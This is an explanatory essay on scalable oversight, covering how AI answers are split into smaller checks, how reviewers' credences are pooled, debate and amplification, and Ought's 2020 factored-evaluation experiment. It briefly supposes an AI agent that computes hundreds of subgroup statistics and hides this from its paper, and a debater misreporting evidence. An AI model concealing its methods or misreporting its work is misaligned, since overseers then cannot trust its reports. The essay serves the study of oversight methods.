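# Splitting the review of an AI answer into smaller checks: how reviewers disagree on the parts and how the rule for combining them changes the verdict

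## Why people review AI answers in parts

Reviewing an AI answer in parts means splitting the review into small questions, giving each to a different person, and combining their replies into a verdict on the whole answer. AI safety researchers study the method because it is relevant to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge themselves. It is also useful in everyday settings, because many people already receive AI answers that are too long for them to check or that require knowledge they do not have.

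An AI system can write a literature review or a data analysis in moments, but checking it takes far longer, since the reviewer may have to read the sources, repeat the analysis or ask an expert. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that an answer's length is a poor guide to the work of checking it. A brief reply may include an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. The work also depends on the reviewer's expertise. A claim that a specialist settles in minutes can take a novice days and may be beyond a researcher from another field. They give OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, across 372 families of problems, as an example of the volume to be checked. The manuscripts had reached different stages of checking, and some later had to be revised or withdrawn.

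Even an expert with plenty of time may struggle to review a long piece of work. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole social-science project. The agent makes many decisions that could reasonably have gone another way, and it may break unwritten rules, for instance by calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing only the most surprising one. The finished paper might not show that it did this.

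In a 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, used an example to show why laypeople struggle to judge expert answers. Someone asks whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One answer advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, while another recommends it because it pays for itself over ten years. Both look equally good to a layperson. The asker can't judge by results, which are years away, or check the reasoning without the knowledge they went to an expert for. Stuhlmüller observed that the same person can easily judge answers to smaller questions, such as which factors the most recent clinical trial mentions, and suggested building up from those.

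### A tenant who wants to leave early

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to end a lease early. The shopkeeper gives an AI system the lease and the letters to the landlord, and asks whether the lease will end early. The system says yes, for three reasons: the lease has a break clause, the clause covers this tenant, and the tenant gave notice in time.

A break clause gives the landlord or the tenant the right to end a fixed term before it expires (Shelter, *Using break clauses to end fixed term tenancies*). Careful reading is enough to find one in the contract, but it is harder to tell whether it covers a particular tenant. A right that is personal to the original tenant normally lapses when that tenant first assigns the lease, or transfers it to somebody else (LexisNexis, *Break options*). A shopkeeper who took over the premises from an earlier business may therefore have no right to end the lease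 early, even though it still contains the clause.

Whether a notice is valid depends mostly on its dates and delivery. According to Davison (2020) in *Interpreting break clauses*, courts interpret break clauses strictly. A tenant counting the days must also allow for the time between posting and delivery. But Shelter notes that a faulty notice can still be valid if anyone reading it would spot the mistake, understand what the sender meant and be safe in acting on it. So a wrong date in the letter is not necessarily a reason for a reviewer to reject the answer.

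The conclusion can be wrong even if all three reasons are true. Many leases attach further conditions to the right to break, and Davison lists some common ones: the tenant is up to date with the rent, gives up occupation and leaves no sublease behind. The AI answer mentions none of these, so a reviewer also needs to check whether its three reasons are enough to support its conclusion.

### From answer to verdict

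To review an answer in parts, a person or an AI system first splits it into *checks*, each a small question about one part of the answer. The lease answer splits into four checks: whether the contract has a break clause, whether the clause covers this tenant, whether notice arrived in time, and whether those three facts are enough to end the lease.

*Reviewers*, the people judging the answer, then take one check each and see only the material for it. The reviewer who checks notice gets the clause, the letter and the proof of delivery, but doesn't learn who first signed the lease. Each reviewer gives a *local judgment*, which can be a yes or no, or a *credence*, a stated probability from 0% to 100% that the claim is true.

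Any one reviewer can make a mistake, so it makes sense to give the same check to several people. If they disagree, a *pooling rule* has to turn their judgments into one result, such as the average credence, the majority view, or the lowest credence anyone gave. Suppose three people check whether the break clause covers the shopkeeper. Two say it does, because they take "the Tenant" to mean whoever holds the lease now. The third says it doesn't, because a definition some pages earlier names the original company. Given these judgments, the check passes under a majority rule but fails under a rule that lets a single objection block it.

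Once each check has a result, a *combination rule* merges the results. For the lease, the natural choice is to require every check to pass, since perfect notice doesn't help a tenant who has no right to give it. Other claims can use a looser rule. Li and colleagues discuss a claim that a reader would accept if a majority of the correct published papers on the subject supported it. A majority rule is sensible there, because the claim can be accepted even if a few checks fail. The pooling rule and the combination rule, with any thresholds they use, together form the *aggregation rule*, which determines whether the verdict is to accept or reject the answer.

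### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose an AI tells a shopkeeper that the notice they gave ends their lease. A *false acceptance* happens when a reviewer approves this answer and it is wrong, so the shopkeeper moves out and still owes rent on the empty shop. A *false rejection* happens when the reviewer rejects the answer although it is right. The shopkeeper might then pay the landlord for a release that the notice had already secured. Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives.

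*Precision* is the share of accepted claims that are true, and *recall* is the share of true claims that reviewers accept. Suppose an AI system makes 100 claims, 60 of them true, and the reviewers accept 40, of which 36 are true. Precision is 36 out of 40, or 90%, and recall is 36 out of 60, or 60%. The four false claims they accepted are false acceptances, and the 24 true claims they rejected are false rejections. A stricter aggregation rule might accept only 20 claims, all of them true, which would raise precision to 100% and lower recall to 33%.

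Neither precision nor recall means much alone. A reviewer can get perfect precision by accepting one obviously true claim and rejecting everything else, or perfect recall by accepting everything, and neither approach is useful. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In 2020, William Saunders and colleagues at Ought ran an experiment in which each reviewer saw one step of an argument. They cared most about precision and wanted as much recall as they could get without losing precision.

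### Factored cognition

The broader question behind that experiment was whether many people, each knowing very little of the context, can do a complex task together. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses that term for solving hard problems by combining small contributions from people who mostly do not know the big picture.

In the project's thought experiment, you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. During that time you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. That adds 25 hours of thinking. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the next layer adds 10,000 assistants and another 2,500 hours, though nobody spends more than 15 minutes on anything. It is an open question what such a pyramid could do, and what it could not do at any size. Learning from a textbook in an unfamiliar field of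 physics, for example, would be difficult to divide. A student normally spends months acquiring the concepts, and it is not obvious how to split that work into 15-minute pieces for different people.

*Factored evaluation* applies task splitting to judging. Each reviewer receives one step of an argument for an answer and says whether that step holds. This is easier than coming up with the answer, but it shares the main weakness of all such schemes, which is that they depend on a good split. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes task splitting as a core strategy for scalable oversight, but warns that some tasks do not split naturally and that a subtask that is vague or has lost its context can introduce errors.

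### Amplification and debate

Two 2018 proposals for supervising AI made these questions matter to AI researchers. Both start from the fact that developers train AI systems on human feedback, which is only as good as the reviewer's ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI on tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can carry out or judge. The method, *iterated amplification*, gives a person several copies of the AI system as assistants. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, for example, the person splits the question into which design is more useful, which costs less and what might go wrong with each. The copies answer these subquestions, and the person combines the answers, which requires value judgments such as how much risk is tolerable.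 The AI system trains on the result until it can give answers of that quality unaided, and the cycle repeats with better assistants. At first the system answers at random, so the person is in effect working alone, but later the person mostly coordinates the assistants' work.

The scheme assumes that a person working with several copies of the AI can do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be slight, and the splitting can be very inefficient. Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme with a hand-written program that split toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network. They said these tests could not show whether people can split interesting real questions.

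*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes another approach, called *debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the lease case, one system would defend the answer, and the other might reply that the break right belonged only to the original tenant, who assigned the lease years ago. The judge would not need to have thought of assignment, only to follow the point once the other system had made it.

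Amplification and debate have much in common, and Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. In amplification, a person gives feedback on one step at a time, while in debate the judge usually reads the whole exchange from start to finish before choosing a winner. A judge who has read everything can notice that a debater's eighth statement contradicts the third, which none of eight reviewers could do if they had each read only one statement.

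A judge can read the whole exchange without reading the whole answer. If the answer is a 100-page report, the debaters show the judge only the passages in dispute. The exchange itself can also be too long for the judge to take in. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a person can take in only three neighbouring ones at a time. Such a judge would still be good enough in theory, but they suspected that people would judge less well that way. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats debates too long for a person to follow as one of the method's limits.

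In a recent form of debate proposed by Li and colleagues, a debater called Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. Her opponent, Bob, picks one to dispute, Alice splits that one in turn, and after a fixed number of rounds a person judges the one remaining subclaim instead of doing a full reading. Bob can do well even by picking at random. If Alice reports that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim when in truth no majority does, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of those she counts on her side, so a random pick among them has at least a one in four chance of hitting a false report, and a few repetitions will probably expose her. If she had reported 50 papers out of 99, one false report could have tipped the majority, and Bob might have had to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win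 outright by showing that Alice's split is too sensitive to small errors, as it is when a majority is narrow.

### What the proposals take for granted

Both original proposals assume a lot about the human judges. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute observe that current schemes rely on one person to judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They expect that on hard questions, experts will still disagree about some subtasks. Splitting still helps as long as people judge the subtasks more accurately than they would judge the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true for the research tasks the paper considers.

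Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how the results of the checks are combined. Most schemes treat this step as straightforward, as if the conclusion followed from the parts by deduction. In practice each result is uncertain, and the uncertainties can be linked. Ten papers that point to the same conclusion are weaker evidence than they seem if they share a mistaken assumption. Similarly, in the lease example, if the landlord and the shopkeeper signed an amendment that never reached the AI system, the reviewers are all working from an out-of-date contract, and several checks can go wrong together.

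Anyone who reviews an answer in parts needs to know how far reviewers agree on the same check, and how much the verdict depends on the rule for combining their judgments. If three reviewers give the same credence, taking the average, the majority or the lowest figure leads to the same result for that check, and only the rule for combining the checks can still change the verdict. The more the reviewers disagree, the more the result depends on the rule for pooling their credences.

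## Ways to split an answer into checks

The AI system that answered the shopkeeper's question about the lease gave its reasons one by one, so its answer was easy to split. Most long answers mix reasons, background and conclusions in the same paragraphs, so somebody has to decide what the checks will be. Researchers mostly use clause lists, claim trees, rubrics or requirement lists. Clause lists and claim trees start from what the answer claims, while rubrics and requirement lists start from what a good answer would have to get right and so can reveal omissions.

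### Clause lists

The simplest method is to cut the answer into short statements. A reviewer checks one statement at a time against a source and marks it as supported or not. The answer's score is usually the share of supported statements.

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) used this method on summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. They found that whole sentences held too much information to judge at once, so they split the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation marks, which mostly produced single clauses. Three freelancers with relevant experience marked each clause as faithful to the original or not, and the summary's score was the average of the marks. These scores varied less between reviewers than ratings of whole summaries did.

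An average treats all clauses as equally important. Suppose a reviewer of the lease answer finds that the break clause doesn't cover the shopkeeper, while the other two reasons pass. The answer still scores 67%, even though the shopkeeper has no right to leave.

Irrelevant statements can also raise the score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) studied AI models trained to make fewer factual errors. One training method rewarded a model for every claim that the evidence supported, relevant to the question or not, and 36% of the biographies it wrote contained irrelevant claims. When Amatya and colleagues ignored such claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. By the same logic, an accurate paragraph about the history of the shop would improve the lease answer's score.

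### Claim trees

A claim tree, unlike a clause list, records which statements support which. For its 2020 experiment, Ought built trees about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a root claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then wrote subclaims to support the root claim and chose quotes from the review to support each subclaim. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that might undermine a step.

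Some reviewers saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and gave a credence that it was true given those quotes. Others saw the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and gave a credence that the root claim was true, "assuming all of the subclaims are true".

In a tree for the lease answer, the root claim is that the lease will end early, and the three reasons are the subclaims. One reviewer is given the subclaim that the break clause covers the shopkeeper and the clause itself. An opponent can add the definition of "the Tenant" from some pages earlier. The reviewer of the root claim assumes, without checking, that the clause exists, that it covers the shopkeeper and that the notice arrived on time, and then considers whether the lease would have to end. At this step, the opponent can quote the line that makes the right to break depend on paying the rent.

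The reviewer of a subclaim does a *statement check*, judging whether a claim is true given the evidence. The reviewer at the top does an *inference check*, judging whether a conclusion follows from certain claims, whether or not they are true. An answer can pass one check and fail the other. If the shopkeeper owes rent, all three reasons may be true and the conclusion still false. If the notice was late, one of the facts is wrong, though the reasoning may be sound.

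A clause list normally contains only statement checks. Adding the conclusion as another statement doesn't help much, because no document in the file is likely to state that the lease will end. The reviewer who gets that item has to review the whole answer.

Reviewers can miss a gap in an inference when the subclaims seem to add up. In one of Ought's trees, the root claim was that Ebert was glad the film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that he emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Reviewers overlooked that none of these shows the politics was what he was glad about. He was in fact excited about the film's artistic take on history.

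True statements can even add up to a false account. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces *MontageLie*, a benchmark of texts made from recaps of television episodes and summaries of books, in which the individual claims are correct but the overall narrative is wrong. Something similar could happen with the lease if the previous tenant gave notice and then transferred the lease to the shopkeeper. An answer could report that the shopkeeper took over the lease and that the tenant gave notice. Both statements are true, but a reader would conclude that the shopkeeper gave the notice.

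Evidence can also mislead when different documents each support one part of a claim but no single event fits all the parts. For example, one letter might show that the shopkeeper gave notice and another that a notice reached the landlord in March, even though the March notice was about a parking space. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had AI judges split claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for support for each part. This made the judges less accurate in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%, then recovered to 78.7% when the judge also compared the evidence with the full claim. The models were small, and a stronger judge might lose less accuracy.

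### Rubrics

A rubric is a set of yes/no criteria for answers to a particular question, and its writer can prepare it before seeing any answer. A reviewer gets the answer and one criterion and decides whether the answer meets it. A property lawyer's rubric for the lease question might require the answer to identify who holds the right to break and to warn the tenant about unpaid rent. The shopkeeper's answer fails the second criterion even if every sentence in it is true. A clause list can't catch this omission because a method that takes its units from a text can't account for relevant information that the text omits, as Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*.

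A criterion that checks only whether an answer mentions something can't show whether the answer is correct. An answer that wrongly tells the shopkeeper the rent is up to date still mentions the rent, so a good rubric also needs criteria for correctness.

Experts wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test of how AI models answer health questions, and for PaperBench, a test of whether AI systems can reproduce AI research. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) describes an approach that takes less human work. Its benchmark has 130 tasks that require long web searches, such as finding several pieces of furniture that fit a set of requirements. For each task, an AI model drafted a program that applies the rubric, and people corrected the draft in two rounds. AI judges then applied the criteria. The average rubric has 34 criteria, or 50 items counting the headings that group them, and the largest has 357 criteria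 and 603 items. Building the benchmark still took over 1,000 hours of human work.

The *Mind2Web 2* rubrics are trees in which a judge answers the individual criteria and a program uses those results to score the broader criteria above them. Some branches are checked in order. If a task asks for a paper and its first author's email address, and the answer names the wrong paper, the program doesn't check the email. For the lease, it would make sense to settle who has the right to break it before counting the days of notice.

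Other rubrics are flat lists. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on 1,500 cases from HealthBench and another benchmark with expert criteria. A model recovered slightly more of the experts' criteria when asked to develop a rubric branch by branch than when asked for a flat list. With the same number of attempts, it recovered 57.4% against 56.8% according to one AI judge, and 43.9% against 41.1% according to another.

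They also tested whether the tree helps an AI judge apply the criteria. They edited correct answers to break particular criteria and asked the judge to identify exactly which ones. The judge did worse when it first picked the branches that seemed to have a problem and then looked only inside those, because once it had wrongly cleared a branch, it never saw the criteria below. It did better when it judged every criterion separately but could see the headings above each one, beating the flat list in all six comparisons by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Accuracy never exceeded 42% in any version of the test. Still, the result suggests a simple way to help human reviewers too. Someone judging "Is the date right?" would probably do better if they knew that the question belonged under "Did the notice reach the landlord in time?"

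Choosing criteria by how well they work can let in invalid ones. Qian and colleagues also selected revised criteria purely by how well they separated strong answers from weak ones and how consistently two AI judges applied them. Almost 18% of the criteria selected this way were invalid for the task.

### Requirement lists

Some claims are long lists of conditions, so a reviewer who can't check them all can check a sample. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. This means every session fits the availability of its speakers and room, and no two overlapping sessions share a speaker or a room. The organiser notices that Lee is both a keynote speaker and a panellist, and asks whether Lee can attend both sessions. The AI system has to show where Lee appears in the schedule. If Lee's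 half-hour keynote starts at 10:00 and the panel starts at 10:15, the schedule has a conflict.

A single failure like this is enough to reject the claim, but accepting it is harder because a conference with 40 sessions has 780 pairs, and the organiser can only check some of them. An organiser who only checked the keynote speakers would never find a clash between two minor panels. Drawing pairs at random gives every pair the same chance of being checked, and an AI system can't prepare for the ones the organiser will pick. Each reviewer sees two entries and reports whether they clash. No inference check is needed, since a schedule that passes every comparison has no conflicts by definition.

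For the lease, the checks would include whether the break clause covers this tenant, the notice is valid, the rent is paid, the shop is empty and no sublease remains. A reviewer can do all five. When one requirement covers many facts, a reviewer who checks only a sample may miss an error. Ten years of monthly rent means 120 payments, and a reviewer who checked 12 at random would miss a single unpaid month nine times out of ten. A full statement of the account would be a much better check.

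Checking only a sample of the parts works better when the verdict is an average than when a single failure can defeat the claim. When Krishna and colleagues kept a random half of each reviewer's marks, the summaries stayed in nearly the same order. The rank correlation with the order from the full set of marks was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order.

### How small the parts should be

Small parts are easier to judge because the reviewer has to look for only one thing, but they can lose pronouns, qualifiers and conditions. Suppose the AI system writes that the tenant can end the lease after the fifth year if the rent is up to date. Splitting this too finely might give a reviewer the claim "The tenant can end the lease." A lenient reviewer will accept it, leaving the conditions unchecked, while a strict reviewer will reject it for an error the AI system didn't make. *ConflictScore*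 (2026) notes the same problem with statements that include exceptions, which can get one score as a single qualified claim and another when split into several simple ones.

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, start with the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. One can split it by state, then go on to "at least one state has implemented a ban" and finally to "California exists". They suggest asking whether the context lost in splitting would change the verdict. Their example is a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's free-market views. A program might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations." A fact-checker could then find Smith opposing regulations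 on healthcare and reject the claim, although the original sentence was right.

To measure how often this happens, they compared each claim with a version that included as much context as possible. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the program that split the text and the search engine that supplied the evidence. Reading the claims can turn up fewer problems. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from longer answers. They found one that misstated its source and 13, or 3.2%, that a reader couldn't interpret without the surrounding text. The two studies used different answers and programs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the claim about John Smith would easily pass a reading test, since nothing in it looks incomplete.

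Putting context back into a claim can also cause problems. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) discuss a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. If the answer is about the Swedish footballer of that name, the claim has to identify her, or a fact-checker may accept evidence about somebody else. But if the claim also includes her birth date and club, few sources will confirm all of it. One wrong detail can also lead a fact-checker to reject a claim whose main point is right. Gunjal and Durrett recommend adding only what is needed to identify the subject, and preferring details that many sources mention.

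The way an answer is split can change its score a great deal. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues used seven methods to split the same AI-written biographies. The methods averaged between 20 and 44 subclaims per biography, and the share that an AI judge found supported ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a method based on grammatical analysis, which turned a mention of civil rights into the subclaim "Rights are civil". The other six methods all scored between 33.0% and 35.3%, so the number of subclaims mattered less than whether they were sensible.

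Context made a larger difference. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) scored the same set of biographies in three ways. The AI judge found 33.0% of the subclaims supported when it saw them without context, as in "He was a director." The figure was 46.0% when a model added context to the subclaims, and 61.5% when context was added before splitting and the judge also saw the sentence each subclaim came from. A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, because a fact that a model adds to several subclaims can be counted several times.

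Studies disagree about whether splitting makes AI judges more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports no consistent gain from splitting claims into two to four facts, which took two to four times as much computation. In *CREDENCE* (2026), a new splitting method was more accurate than an older one on all five datasets, by 1 to 22 percentage points.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, trace much of this disagreement to the evidence that comes with each subclaim. They split 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into subclaims, and had doctoral students mark the passages relevant to each one. Splitting helped an AI judge when each subclaim came with its own passages. It didn't help, and often hurt, when every subclaim came with the evidence for the whole rumour. This supports giving each reviewer of the lease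 answer only the material for their own check. But somebody then has to know which passages matter, because a careful reviewer who receives the break clause without the definition of "the Tenant" can still reach the wrong result.

### Who does the splitting

The author of an answer knows its reasoning best, but also has the most to gain from splitting it in a way that makes it look good. The AI system that gave three reasons for the lease to end didn't list the rent as a fourth thing to check. In Ought's experiment, the expert who made up a false root claim also wrote the subclaims defending it.

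A rival can correct for this, which is why Ought had a different expert supply rebuttals. But that expert could only quote from the review. When the problem was missing evidence, as with the film banned in China, no quote could show it. The rival in Li and colleagues' debate protocol is less restricted and can attack the split itself.

A third party, such as the lawyer who writes a rubric, has no stake in the answer and can ask about things that neither side mentioned. However, this takes expert time for every new question.

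Splitting text with a model is cheap, but the resulting claims vary widely between programs. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four programs on answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and got between 7,420 and 27,717 claims. The program with the fewest claims covered only 56% of the checkable information, while the one with the most covered 92%, but 11% of its claims didn't follow from the original text. Their own program, Claimify, drops a sentence if it can't determine the meaning. For example, the statement that AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that each company made progress in both fields or in one. Dropping such sentences avoids checking the wrong claim, but leaves them unchecked unless a person looks at them.

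The mistakes a model makes when splitting text are not always serious. For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks answers to veterinary questions, researchers read 120 passages that a model had split and found problems in 11. In five of these, the split had slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the splits changed the scores only a little.

Another model or a person can check the split. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a checklist that a model uses to judge whether the subclaims can stand alone and preserve the relationships in the original sentence. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a way to check AI-produced research results in which the person responsible for a claim states it in advance and later reviews how the tools have split it. When there are too many claims to review, that person looks at the ones on which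 the tools disagree or whose meaning seems to have changed. This leaves out any claim that all the tools misread in the same way. If every tool wrongly takes "the Tenant" to mean the shopkeeper, nothing in the records will look wrong, and only someone who knows what the lease meant will notice the mistake.

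## The 2020 experiment in which each reviewer saw one step

The experiment with film reviews followed an earlier one that had become unmanageable. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game, played in 2019, in which a reviewer had to work out what a critic at the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. The reviewer could read at most 650 characters, so never saw the critic's whole text. Two experts who had read it each offered an answer, and one of them was trying to mislead the reviewer. Before choosing, the reviewer could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, one honestly and one not, and a new reviewer had to decide between their answers, perhaps by asking more questions. The experts could say anything as long as they didn't misquote the text.

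These games could grow very large. One had run for more than two months without a final answer, although 22 people had worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions. Participants also made avoidable mistakes, such as misreading a question, and one such mistake could let the dishonest expert win. The team at Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. It planned to have several people do each task and vote, and to start again with very small trees. William Saunders had suggested one of the strategies tried in the game, in which the experts wrote out a complete argument at the start, in a standard format, and that argument was then checked. The claim trees in the next experiment took much the same form.

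### How the experiment worked

Ought published the new experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. It covered 51 film reviews, with one root claim about each. Ought's employees wrote the claims and the trees. The expert who wrote each claim had to be at least 90% sure either that it was true or that it was false, and the expert's opinion counted as the correct answer. The main analysis used the 49 claims for which at least four people judged every step. The experts considered 24 of these true and 25 false.

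Each claim came in three versions, so that the team could see how much the argument helped reviewers. At depth 0, reviewers saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of quotes supporting the claim and up to 200 characters of rebuttal quotes, chosen by a second expert who was trying to undermine it. Each side had a sentence or two from a review of up to 5,000 characters. At depth 2, the first expert put subclaims between the root claim and the quotes. These trees had 4.2 steps on average, and each reviewer judged one step without seeing the review or the other steps.

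The reviewers made 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. Each judgment was a credence with a short written explanation. An average of 7.5 people judged each of the 207 steps at depth 2.

The team turned these credences into a verdict by first taking a chosen percentile of the credences for each step. If four reviewers give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, a quarter of the way up the ranked list. The step passed if this figure was above a chosen threshold, and the team accepted the root claim only if every step in its tree passed. A lower percentile gives more weight to the most doubtful reviewers.

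### Results at each depth

At depth 0, where reviewers had no argument to read, their median credence was 50% for true and false claims alike. When they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right, a little worse than chance. This matters for the other results because it means reviewers couldn't spot false claims from the wording or from what they already knew about the films.

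For each depth, the team then looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. The last row shows accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right.

| | Depth 0: root claim only | Depth 1: quotes | Depth 2: subclaims and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
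| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The first column shows roughly how much this kind of search can inflate a method's results. The reviewers at depth 0 had no information to judge by, yet the best setting gave perfect precision because it accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. That would happen nearly a quarter of the time with two claims picked at random. Accuracy was 55%, although reviewers with no information can't be expected to do better than chance. A fair baseline for the other two columns is therefore about 55%, which they beat by 10 and 14 percentage points.

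A better reason to think the arguments helped is that accuracy at depths 1 and 2 was above chance for a range of settings, not just the best ones. Depth 0 had no such range. The reviewers were therefore getting some information from a few hundred characters of text, but not enough to find even half of the true claims without accepting more false ones.

It is much less clear that splitting the argument into subclaims helped. Reviewers accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim with depth-2 trees than with depth-1 trees, and Ought said its results didn't show whether the two depths differed significantly. The deeper trees needed four and a half times as many judgments. They also had an advantage, because a reviewer judging the root claim could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while a depth-1 reviewer saw 400 characters in all. Some of the extra text was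 standard wording that carried no information, so the difference in useful text was smaller.

This gap is important because factored evaluation is meant for judging arguments that are too long for one person. A depth-1 tree has a single step, so it shows only that people can judge a claim from a few quotes. The team hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5 and to check claims about whole collections of books in the same way. That would be worth the work only if reviewers did better with more levels. Depths 1 and 2 may have been too similar to show a difference, as the team suggested, and comparing depth 1 with a much deeper tree might have revealed one.

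### Disagreement about the same step

Reviewers who saw exactly the same evidence often gave widely different probabilities for a claim, with some thinking it likely and others unlikely. The team had expected them to agree on most steps, with occasional mistakes that pooling would smooth out.

The reviewers also tended to believe what they read. They gave higher credences to true claims than to false ones, but the average credence was above 50% for most of the false ones too. The experts who wrote the false claims thought them much more obviously false than the reviewers did. Some true claims got very high credences from nearly everybody, but there was no false claim that nearly everybody rejected.

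Reviewers don't seem to have been credulous in general, since the median at depth 0 was 50%. More likely, a false claim looked better once somebody had found the best quotes for it. The second expert's rebuttals were meant to prevent this, but evidently often failed.

This is why averaging the credences would have been a poor choice; Ought reported that it would have led to more false acceptances. The low credences were the useful signal. The team took the 25th percentile of the credences for each step, then found the lowest of these figures in each tree. That lowest figure was below 25% in nine trees with false root claims and in only one with a true root claim. In those nine trees, at least about a quarter of the reviewers of some step had seen a serious problem with it, even if most of the others had not.

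The judgments may not have been fully independent. The pool of participants was small, so many judged more than one step of the same tree, and seeing one step could affect how they judged another. The team tried to schedule people on different trees, asked them whether another step had influenced them, and excluded their judgments if so. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. These precautions probably removed most of the problem, but they relied partly on participants noticing that they had been influenced.

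### Three verdicts from one set of judgments

Because the credences were spread so widely, the choice of percentile and threshold greatly affected the results. Ought reported the precision, recall and accuracy of three settings for the same 49 depth-2 trees. Since 24 of the root claims were true and 25 were false, we can calculate how many true and false claims each setting accepted.

| Setting | Claims accepted | Of these, false | Precision | Recall | Verdicts that were right |
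|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile above 29% | 10 | 1 | 90% | 38% | 33 of 49 |
| 25th percentile above 50% | 20 | 8 | 60% | 50% | 29 of 49 |
| 50th percentile above 75% | 10 | 4 | 60% | 25% | 27 of 49 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 25 of 49 |

In the first setting, the 1st percentile of seven or eight credences is practically the lowest one. The average tree received about 32 judgments, and a single credence well below 29% on any step was normally enough to reject it. Only ten trees were accepted, and nine of them had true root claims.

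The third setting also accepted ten claims, but four of those were false. It uses the median reviewer's view, so how strongly the most doubtful reviewers object doesn't matter, even though the 75% threshold looks strict. In an experiment where most people were inclined to believe false claims, this ignored the best evidence against them. The setting was right about only two more claims than a rule that rejects everything.

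The results at both settings with 60% precision are hard to distinguish from luck. Accepting ten of the 49 trees at random would yield at least six true claims about a third of the time, and accepting 20 would yield at least 12 about one time in six. Getting nine true claims from ten random picks is much less likely, at about one chance in 240. That result would be good evidence that the method worked if the team had chosen the first setting before collecting the data.

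But the team chose all of these settings afterwards. The threshold it had fixed in advance, based on earlier work, was no use because the experiment turned out to be too different. Only a few of the possible settings gave both high precision and high accuracy. When someone tries hundreds of settings on 49 trees, some will look good by chance, and nobody can tell which from the same trees. One way to find out would be to apply the best-performing rule, unchanged, to a new set of claims.

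The first setting also has a practical problem. Some steps had exactly four judgments and others had more. If one doubter can reject a tree, a step judged by twelve people is more likely to cause a rejection than an equally sound step judged by four. The team collected extra judgments where it could, partly to keep participants supplied with work, so the strictness of the rule depended to some extent on scheduling.

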